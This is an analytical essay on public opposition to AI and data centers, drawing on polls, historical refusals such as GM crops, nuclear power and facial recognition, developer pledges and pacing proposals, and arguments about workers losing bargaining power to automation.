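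**Electricity prices** are a stronger candidate. If people mainly fear higher bills, opposition should be concentrated among those who expect an increase, and a believable guarantee should reduce it. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, 67% cited rising energy bills as a reason for opposition, according to Fortune (2026). In the November poll, people who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than those who expected it to raise them. But that difference fell by about half when the analysis also included beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life.

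Perceived quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor in that analysis. But it may partly reflect the opposition it is supposed to explain, because someone who has already decided against a data center will probably say that it would make life worse.

A separate Caltech experiment varied how the question described a data center's electricity use. Some respondents read a comparison with 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter. More than 60% were opposed, and the wording made little difference. No version of the question promised anyone a lower bill, though.

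*Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026) reports that Milltown found attitudes toward AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data center did. If distrust of these companies were the cause, people should also oppose their other buildings. The blogger Andy Masley replies that Amazon's warehouses are popular, and that Americans mostly like Google, Amazon and Microsoft when pollsters name them. This is good evidence against people opposing data centers to punish their owners. It doesn't rule out a narrower distrust, since someone can be happy with Amazon's deliveries and still not believe its promises about the local water supply.

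*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, a survey experiment in Germany, found a strong preference for German or European data center operators over American or Chinese ones. The effect was large even compared with that of substantial increases in electricity prices.

### Dislike of AI, and what it can't explain

The last rival explanation is that people oppose data centers because they dislike AI. If so, they should object more to a data center that runs AI than to one that runs something else. In August, Public First found that support for building more data centers in America exceeded opposition by 18 points when their purpose was banking, video streaming and photo storage, but fell two points short of opposition when the purpose was training AI models.

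That 20-point difference comes close to separating objections to the building from objections to AI. But the question did not hold size, noise and power use constant, and Masley points out that people may correctly assume AI data centers are much larger. The poll also asked about the whole country, so it can't show how people would react to two otherwise identical buildings in their own town. Office space for a new AI laboratory scored only +5 in the same poll, below data centers for banking. That result is harder to explain by size, because offices don't use unusual amounts of water or power.

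The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities but judge a data center by their opinion of the AI industry.

Opponents themselves mention AI much less often. Masley cites a Gallup poll from May in which between 14% and 27% of opponents raised AI when explaining their opposition in their own words. The blog post *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* disagrees, arguing that people often don't know why they are opposed. Experiments can detect an influence that respondents don't mention.

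Even so, dislike of AI can't easily explain why opposition to local data centers surged in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that views of AI barely changed during the four months in which opposition rose. The share expecting AI to affect the country negatively over ten years was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference within the margin of error. Heavy users of AI were much less pessimistic about it than nonusers, but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% versus 64%).

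Attitudes toward AI may therefore help explain who opposes data centers, but not why opposition has increased. News coverage and the growing number of proposals are plausible causes. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* found that in January, 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. However, worried people may also seek out more news. The speed of the change fits Stuart and colleagues' view that most people copy the apparent majority.

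### How software differs from a mine

AI software can reach a town without anyone applying for permission, so there may be no hearing to attend and no deadline by which opponents must organize. Procedural fairness is hard to apply because the people affected were never part of a procedure.

The harm from AI is also more dispersed than the harm from a mine. If a mine does $10 million of damage to 100 households, each loses $100,000, which is reason enough to hire a lawyer. If an AI app does the same amount of damage to a million customers, each loses $10 and probably won't sue or protest.

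When software replaces workers, a few people lose a great deal. But they may be spread over 100 cities and never meet, and dismissal removes them from the workplace where they might have organized. The mining model accounts for how much harm people suffer, but to predict resistance to AI it also has to account for whether they can find one another.

Many of AI's critics use it. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 21% said they had not used it in the previous month. Even if every nonuser wanted more regulation, at least about 47% of Americans both use AI and want the government to do more about it. Their use is consistent with their criticism, because someone who stops using AI loses its benefits immediately and does almost nothing to slow its spread, and some employees have no choice. It is therefore hard to infer from widespread use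 that people accept AI, or from disapproval in polls that customers will leave.

People who use AI more tend to view it less negatively. Among nonusers, 54% expected AI to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, and the gap remained after controlling for age, party, income and other differences. Using AI may have improved people's opinions of it, or people who already liked AI may use it more.

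Refusing a mine leaves the ore in the ground, but a town that refuses a data center can still receive AI services from one in another state or country. In a Rainey Center poll, 48% of voters wanted the United States to put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centers went overseas, while 28% wanted to make it easier to build them at home. Moving a data center abroad resolves a resident's worry about a local river, but not an accountant's worry about losing their job to AI.

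### Why people aim at the building

Americans have voted on data centers in dozens of places but have almost never been able to vote on whether an employer may replace its staff with software. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that people focus on the buildings because they are physical things people can hope to do something about. If that is right, some of the opposition is misdirected. A county that rejects a data center may avoid the noise while its hospital and bank keep automating their offices.

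In 1965, experts proposed a National Data Center that would gather federal records about Americans in one place. The privacy scholar Arthur Miller called the idea a "lightning rod" for the discontent that computers had caused. The government never built the center, and computers spread anyway. But the controversy drew Congress's attention to what agencies did with personal records and helped lead to the Privacy Act of 1974. This precedent suggests that people may win changes by attacking a substitute target if lawmakers then take up the underlying complaint.

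### Genetically modified crops

Opposition to mines is a poor guide to whether people can refuse a technology everywhere. Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize* instead uses the European protests of the late 1990s against genetically modified (GM) crops to assess whether protests could bring about an American-led pause in AI development within five years. Harrison chose the case because, like AI, GM technology looked revolutionary and highly profitable, and powerful companies were eager to deploy it.

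European resistance to GM crops outlasted the European Union's halt on new approvals, which ran from the late 1990s to 2004. By 2022, farmers in only two European countries were growing them. Quemada (2022), in *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, attributes this largely to public hostility to "industrial" farming, which shaped very cautious regulations. In June 2026, the EU was still moving toward a separate law for gene-edited crops, according to *Britain must finally embrace gene editing* (2026), a Spectator opinion article that favors the technology.

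GM opponents had targets that AI's opponents lack. Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come* describes how protesters in Britain and New Zealand could find and destroy crops in the field, and how they campaigned at supermarkets. Supermarkets were especially useful targets because a few chains could remove GM ingredients on behalf of millions of customers. Those customers gave up little, since food without GM ingredients tasted the same and cost about as much.

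The refusal was also selective. Europe went on importing GM soybeans for animal feed, where shoppers couldn't see them. People also continued to support medical biotechnology. *Not Invented Here #5*, from the IEA, a free-market think tank, puts average support for food biotechnology about 30 percentage points below support for medical biotechnology. Opinion on AI looks similarly selective. Of the 13 areas of life in the Annenberg survey, medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to help than to harm.

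### Nuclear power

In November 1978, after Austria had built and paid for a nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf, 50.5% of voters rejected it. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the reactor never operated. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and closed its remaining plants. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, voters rejected it again in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident.

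Swedish voters chose in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. Sweden had closed only two of its 12 reactors by then, and parliament dropped the plan that year. Austria had given up a plant that nobody yet relied on, whereas Sweden would have had to replace a large part of its electricity.

Unpopularity alone didn't close nuclear plants in the United States. Since 2001, local opposition to a nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% in polls and is now 53%, according to Fortune (2026). Opposition to AI data centers is higher, at 70%. Most existing reactors still kept running throughout those years. New reactor orders had all but stopped in the late 1970s, at least as much because of rising costs as because of protest.

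### Facial recognition after Clearview

Facial recognition is the closest precedent because it is AI software. In 2019, San Francisco barred its own agencies from using it, and other cities followed. In January 2020, *The New York Times* revealed that a small company, Clearview AI, had copied more than three billion photographs from websites and was selling police a tool to search them by face. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police.

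The large companies' withdrawal left police with fewer suppliers of facial recognition, but they need only one, and Clearview kept selling. Some governments also eased their restrictions. In 2022, Virginia loosened the limits it had placed on local police use in 2021, and New Orleans relaxed its 2020 ban amid concern about violent crime.

An Illinois law worked better. It requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints, and it lets individuals sue. In a 2022 settlement of a case under that law, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide. The plaintiffs could enforce the law without blockading a site or finding an official willing to act for them, but they did need a company within a court's jurisdiction.

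In these cases, refusal lasted longest where a legal rule kept it in force after the protests faded and where people gave up little by refusing. Austria's ban, Italy's second referendum and Europe's restrictions on GM crops meet both conditions reasonably well. Sweden and New Orleans gave way when officials decided that refusing meant giving up too much. General-purpose AI looks more like Sweden's electricity than Austria's unopened reactor, because businesses and households already depend on it and, as models improve, they will lose more by giving it up. Narrow uses that offer most people little, such as identifying strangers by their faces, should be easier to refuse permanently.

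## How AI developers respond to refusal

A company that fears refusal may change its behavior before anyone passes a law. The best evidence comes from pulp mills, which once polluted nearby air and rivers. In *Social License and Environment Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) asked why many mills polluted less than their permits allowed.

### Why pulp mills went beyond the law

The researchers studied 14 mills in Washington State, Georgia, British Columbia, Australia and New Zealand. All made bleached pulp with the same technology, so differences in pollution were more likely to come from a mill's surroundings than from its machinery. The evidence included about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, environmental activists and others who knew the mills.

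The nine American and Canadian mills with comparable records released, on average, less than 40% of the amounts their permits allowed for the two main water pollutants. Part of the gap was a safety margin against accidental violations, but some spending had nothing to do with legal compliance. After receiving at least 300 complaints a year, one mill spent $13 million on odor controls that no law required. Its managers said they wanted to pacify the community.

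The most useful comparison is between two mills in the same American state, under the same laws and regulators. The cleaner mill stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices, and several environmental groups watched the water around it. The dirtier mill was the main employer in a small company town. Its owner also seemed to be richer, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain why it was dirtier.

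Gunningham and colleagues could not measure how much pressure each mill faced, and they relied heavily on explanations from managers, who may prefer to credit concern for the neighbors rather than fear of the regulator. Law clearly mattered too. In *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, the same researchers (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham) found that stricter regulation and growing political pressure had brought large improvements over 30 years. In British Columbia, the discovery of dioxin in shellfish in 1988 set off a Greenpeace campaign, and new regulations followed within a year. The highest discharge of chlorinated compounds from any mill in the province fell from 6 kilograms per ton in 1991 to about 0.7 in 1998.

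Competition limited how much a mill could spend on reducing pollution. The paper company Champion spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut chlorinated discharges far below the level that regulators later required. Pulp prices then fell while the mill had much larger capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999. A Canadian company invested early in chlorine-free pulp, lost money because customers would not pay extra for it, and replaced its managing director. Gunningham and colleagues concluded that investors discourage very costly measures unless the law makes competitors pay for them too. The journal version, *Social license and environmental protection* (2004), also attributes the mills' behavior to the interplay of social pressure and economic constraints.

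Gunningham and colleagues describe pulp mills that reduced their odor and discharges, but none that chose to make less pulp. One mill that activists had targeted spent $1 billion on a modernization that made it cleaner and bigger. If AI developers behave the same way, they will pay for power lines and quieter cooling fans long before they agree to sell less automation.

### Paying the neighbors

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, ties AI's social license to its results. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on AI that did not improve things like health, according to Windows Central. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the technology to change outcomes for people, communities, countries and industries. But many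 opponents of data centers complain about bills, noise and secrecy, which a medical breakthrough would not fix.

Microsoft had addressed some of these complaints earlier that month in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). According to GeekWire, the company promised that, where it builds, it would pay its full power costs, replenish more water than it uses, refuse local property tax breaks, train local workers, and invest in AI education and community programs. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the change both right and smart. In a blog post quoted by Latitude Media, he wrote that asking the public to share the added electricity costs would be "unfair and politically unrealistic".

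Power Magazine called this a rare voluntary commitment. A month earlier, Amazon had published a study it had commissioned asserting that its data centers already paid all of their electricity costs.

Microsoft's promise that its data centers won't raise consumers' power costs depends on utilities and state regulators, who set the rates. The company says it will ask them to set its rates "high enough" to cover its power and the equipment that delivers it, according to AI News. In Wisconsin, it supports a special rate for very large customers. Once regulators approve such a rate, Microsoft has to pay it, which makes the promise binding in that state. Elsewhere, customers have to rely on the company's word. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won't Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) describes the pledge as an attempt to head off customer anger and says it is unclear how Microsoft will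 meet its goals.

Household electricity bills could rise even if Microsoft pays every cost that regulators assign to it. Suppose it covers the full cost of serving a data center, but the data center's demand raises the market price of power by $2 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would then pay an extra $20. To check whether Microsoft had kept its promise, someone would have to estimate what power would have cost without the data center. The promise about property taxes is much easier to check because tax breaks usually leave a public record.

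OpenAI made a similar electricity pledge for its Stargate data centers in January 2026. In February, Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and to cover the price increases they cause. That would include the household's extra $20 if Anthropic calculated it correctly. In March, several of the largest technology companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to pay for their data centers' power. Five states also passed laws in 2026 to protect other customers from these costs. The laws are more dependable than the pledges because a company can't drop them when money is short.

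Such promises can be profitable even when no law requires them. Suppose a finished data center will bring in income with a present value of $10 billion, and a dispute would keep it idle for a year. At a 10% discount rate, the delay would cost the owner about $910 million. Extra power charges of $50 million a year, paid indefinitely, have a present value of $500 million, so the owner gains by paying them if that reliably prevents the dispute. If paying works only half the time, the expected saving falls to $455 million, and the owner would do better to risk the dispute.

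Payment doesn't slow AI, and it speeds up construction when it wins over opponents. That may be fair to neighbors who only wanted protection from higher bills. One pulp mill made a similar trade, offering residents better drinking water in return for dropping their objections to its emissions.

### Secrecy and persuasion

Developers spend less when residents never get the chance to refuse, which is one attraction of nondisclosure agreements and backup sites. But the pulp mills suggest that secrecy can cost more later. At one mill, a manager admitted that the company had gone behind the community's back and said its "bank account" of goodwill was empty or overdrawn. Residents then opposed its solid waste plans, and the company faced the much higher cost of shipping the waste to a distant site.

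Another mill began briefing a community committee early in its planning. Residents said they wanted no increase in wastewater, and managers learned this early enough to ask the designers to reduce water use in the new installation and offset the rest elsewhere in the plant. Nobody in the community objected to the final plan. An AI company that announces a finished design at its first public meeting has given up the chance to learn about objections while the design is still being developed.

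AI companies and their investors also spend on elections, though not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes state AI laws that it considers burdensome. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

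These sums are small for the industry. The $100 million is about 0.06% of the cost of Oracle's $165 billion Project Jupiter, so a donor with a stake in several such projects could profit from a campaign that only slightly reduced the risk of restrictions. Voters still elected several supporters of data center moratoriums in November, but more of them might have won without the spending, so the results don't show that it failed.

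AI executives have had trouble persuading even the politicians they meet in person. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that people in Washington had come to see AI leaders as a political liability.

### Offers to people who lose work

AI developers have also proposed ways to share the gains from automation. In October 2025, Anthropic published policy ideas that ranged from training grants to taxes on the tokens that AI models produce. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI's growth.

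A developer pays nothing toward a new tax or fund until a government creates it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that governments can keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Workers who lose their jobs next year can't count on a fund that legislators may still be debating.

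The West Coast dockworkers' agreement of 1960 was a firmer bargain because employers were paying people who could stop the ships. Accountants and translators have no such leverage over OpenAI, so a proposal to help them depends on the company's goodwill and lawmakers' interest.

Even a tax on AI might not slow automation much. If software does a task for $1 and a person does it for $20, a 10% tax raises the software's price to $1.10, and the employer still saves $18.90. The tax would raise money for people who lose work, but it would protect a job only where the two costs were already close.

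### Slowing research

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were mainly concerned that AI might soon do AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. By September, the letter had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

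The signers asked for the means to slow down, a smaller request than asking companies to slow down now. They also explained that few companies volunteer because each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Champion had a similar problem with its clean pulp mill.

Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mainly argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. It lists economic disruption among the risks, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Amodei also expected progress to "still seem fast".

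In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He instead proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside companies. Companies would also have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The law would also let the government block the training or release of models that present an unacceptable risk.

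Anthropic took two steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining (the first long stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's reasons, which were to improve security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

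Both steps are modest by outside estimates. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives results from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that favors a much longer slowdown. In the model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

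The waiting period has a larger effect in that model because it applies to every new generation of AI. If companies applied a 60- to 90-day wait to every small improvement from January 2027, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about four weeks if companies kept to it throughout. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

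In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They estimated a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The wait doesn't stop research, since a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates are well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped to gain, though they aren't independent evidence because they come from one model.

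Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. If AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, waiting 14 days after each would total 84 days.

It is hard to say how much the restraint hurts Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. They had fallen below their initial price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery.

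### Whether anyone has sold less automation

Anthropic delayed the training for security and alignment reasons, which are unrelated to whether the public accepts automation at work. A town that rejects a data center or a union that rejects a robot therefore can't credit the delay to its refusal.

Slower research could put more automation on the market. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers move computing capacity from improving models to other uses, including serving customers. In their illustration, the share used for research to make models more capable falls from 64% to 19%, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, about 2.7 times as much. They estimate that a strict version, starting in January 2027, would delay the most dangerous phase of AI progress by a year. An office worker whose job today's models can do might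 lose it sooner, because those models would be easier to get.

A delayed release comes closer to slowing sales, since customers can't buy a model the developer withholds. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule for frontier models, and they connect the delay with employees' belief that the strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. Here too, the stated concern was what the models might do, and Anthropic kept selling the models it had already released.

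The closest case of developers giving up sales after public protest is still facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling to American police in 2020. That market was small for them, and buyers could identify the harm and the product that caused it. Pulp mills faced similar pressure over dioxin in products shoppers bought, such as diapers and coffee filters. When a bank automates its back office, its customers get the same accounts as before, so those who object have little to boycott.

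A developer could also slow down without telling anyone. For example, it might decide not to sell a system designed to replace nurses because it expected an outcry, and outsiders might never hear of the decision. The evidence would be convincing if a developer turned away legal, profitable business while its competitors stayed in the market, and documents showed that public objections were the reason. None of Anthropic's announced slowdowns fits that description.

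### Which promises are binding

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). It followed a series of AI safety failures and addresses model behavior rather than the replacement of workers.

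| Commitment | Legally binding? | Progress by early December 2026 | What it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft pays its full power costs | Where regulators set the rates to match | Depends on each utility and is hard to verify | Nothing |
| White House accord on controls and audits | No | Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic's training delay | No | Due to last until January | Dangerous capabilities, by a few days |
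| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Announced as an experiment | AI research, by weeks if it lasts |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Yes, if Congress enacts it | Proposed | AI research, by months |

Anthropic's work with evaluators is the clearest case of a company starting to do what it promised, though this account comes from Amodei. The training delay will be easy to judge afterward if the company says when training began. The 14-day wait is harder for outsiders to verify because it concerns how Anthropic's researchers use a model that nobody else may have seen. Evaluators with the same access as employees could check it.

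### Whom restraint serves

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. Sacks had already called the September alarm about AI a political ploy by the industry's biggest companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

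Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. Sacks argues that such costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies, so a firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices should be exempt if Congress defines "frontier" carefully. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify, so an exemption would carry some risk.

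Parts of the proposal are odd choices for a company trying to protect its position, which would normally want one national rule and a legal shield. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits. Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait also bind nobody else. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

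The other leading developers have also asked for limits. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI wants developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

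A sincere company and a self-interested one could both ask for such a law, because both would want competitors to bear the same costs. The pulp companies' experience gives even a sincere developer reason to want this. Developers' motives will be easier to judge if Congress does nothing. When VandeHei and Allen wrote, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. A company interested only in protecting its position would not keep to its own limits for another year under those conditions while competitors gained on it.

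Neither motive would do much for people who object to automation itself. None of Amodei's five principles would give employees a say before their employer replaces them with software, or residents a vote on a data center.

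## Whether people can still refuse once AI does the work

People can refuse a project only while someone needs what they are withholding. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove that need gradually, without a sudden jump in its abilities or any AI system trying to seize power. Most people could end up with less say over what happens to them even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

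### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that the economy, culture and the state give people much of what they want, but aren't guaranteed to keep doing so. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and also simply because the institutions can't run without them. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content.

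AI could end this dependence on people. A firm that leaves decisions to people when AI can make them faster and more cheaply will lose business to competitors that use AI, so few firms can hold out alone. An employer that can run without its staff has less reason to please them and less reason to fear a strike.

Two further premises explain why the decline would be hard to stop. Where institutions already reward something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI can pursue that reward more effectively than people do. Losses of human influence in one area also spread to others, as when companies use profits from automation to lobby against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

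The early steps of the argument are easier to accept than the last one, because people can lose bargaining power without losing everything. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but have less influence. If wages doubled while the economy grew tenfold, labor's share of income would fall from 60% to 12%, and workers might not notice a problem for years. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which labor's share falls to zero while wages rise without limit.

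### Which kinds of refusal depend on work

**Strikes** depend on work directly, and they lose force as soon as an employer has another way to get the work done.

Purchases depend indirectly on work, since most people spend what they earn. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that companies would automate too much even though they rely on their customers' incomes. Suppose a firm saves $40,000 a year by replacing a $50,000 employee with software that costs $10,000. If the employee used to spend 1% of their pay on the firm's products, the firm loses $500 in sales, and other businesses lose the rest of the employee's spending. Every firm has the same incentive, so together they can destroy much of the demand they all rely on. Falling wages slow automation somewhat by making people cheaper relative to software, but in the paper's model this doesn't solve the problem.

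Owning **land** gives people a power to refuse that depends much less on having a job. A farmer who loses a job in town still owns the farm, which is more valuable because AI developers need sites and power. But an owner without an income is more likely to sell. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI businesses could eventually outbid people for land and energy, which would leave renters with nothing to withhold.

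**Votes** don't legally depend on having a job, but they have no effect unless people carry out the result. Texas could halt data centers because its grid operator did what the governor ordered. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but fear that politicians will rely on AI to write and explain laws that citizens can no longer follow. This point is weaker than the others, since legislators already rely on staff and lobbyists for much of this work.

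**Noncompliance** may be the most important of the five. Governments rely on most people to pay their taxes without being forced, and on clerks, police officers and soldiers to carry out orders. Any of them can refuse, and a government that mistreats the population also risks angering its own forces, whose families are part of that population. AI could replace many of these people. Losing their ability to refuse would affect voting too, because a defeated leader who wants to stay in office currently needs thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate.

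Strikes and boycotts are therefore likely to weaken first. Control over land and the right to vote could remain effective much longer if courts and officials keep enforcing people's rights.

### Why leverage may rise before it falls

A rough formula gives the loss that a strike imposes:

share of output that needs the strikers × part of their work that the employer cannot replace

In an imaginary insurance office, 100 people process claims in five steps, with 20 people on each step. If they all walk out, managers and temporary staff can do 40% of the work, so the office loses 60% of its output.

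If AI then takes over four of the steps and the office dismisses 80 people, every claim still has to pass through the 20 who remain. A strike still cuts output by 60% if the office can replace only 40% of their work, as before, but it takes a fifth as many people, so each of them has five times as much leverage.

*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, gives a reason why pay could also rise in this situation. In its model, the quality of a product is the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. When machines take over some tasks, workers can spend more time on the rest and do them better, so their income can rise even though they do fewer tasks.

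But if the 20 people in the insurance office strike, it could turn to their 80 former colleagues, who know the business and need work. If it can hire enough of them to do 90% of the strikers' work, the strike would stop only the other 10%. In one version of *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, displaced workers move easily into the remaining jobs, and those jobs slow the economy much less than in the version where workers move slowly. Workers should therefore keep their leverage longer in jobs that require years of training or a license, such as nursing or electrical work.

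Strong leverage can also encourage automation, as the East Coast dockworkers' raise may do. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows that employers target jobs for automation when those jobs pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. The 20 run the same risk if they use their position to win a large raise. Once AI can do the fifth step too, a strike would cost their employer nothing.

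Nobody knows how long the favorable period would last. In the baseline simulation of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), AI takes over all tasks within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. In a faster version, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In a third, automation surges and then slows, and wages collapse but later recover because a long tail of tasks still needs people. Leverage is distinct from wages, but both depend on how hard workers are to replace. The simulations suggest that workers who wait to bargain until automation is nearly finished will be too late.

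### What the extreme scenario for 2030 implies

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out three possible paths for the American economy. The Anthropic Institute, an AI developer's research arm, published the paper. It divides workers into those in cognitive jobs (such as managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) and everyone else. In its scenarios, AI directly affects only the cognitive jobs.

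| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
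| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labor's share of income falls by a quarter, but it is a share of a much larger economy. If output without AI is 100, workers receive

0.452 × 132.4 ≈ 60

which is what they would have received anyway. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income. On these figures workers as a group could still buy as much as before, so a consumer boycott would threaten about the same amount of spending. But income from capital would be 81% higher, and the owners of that capital would have far more to spend on influencing politics.

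The average also hides a large shift among workers. Nearly 18% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, so an employer whose accountants went on strike could easily find replacements. But electricians and construction workers would be scarce, and because they build and wire data centers, they would have considerable leverage over AI developers.

They would have little reason to use it against AI, since AI would have raised their wages by a third, though they might strike for an even larger raise. Their position also might not last, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030.

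Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. The transfer would be roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. Their model leaves out politics, so it can't show whether anyone would vote for the transfer or have the power to demand it.

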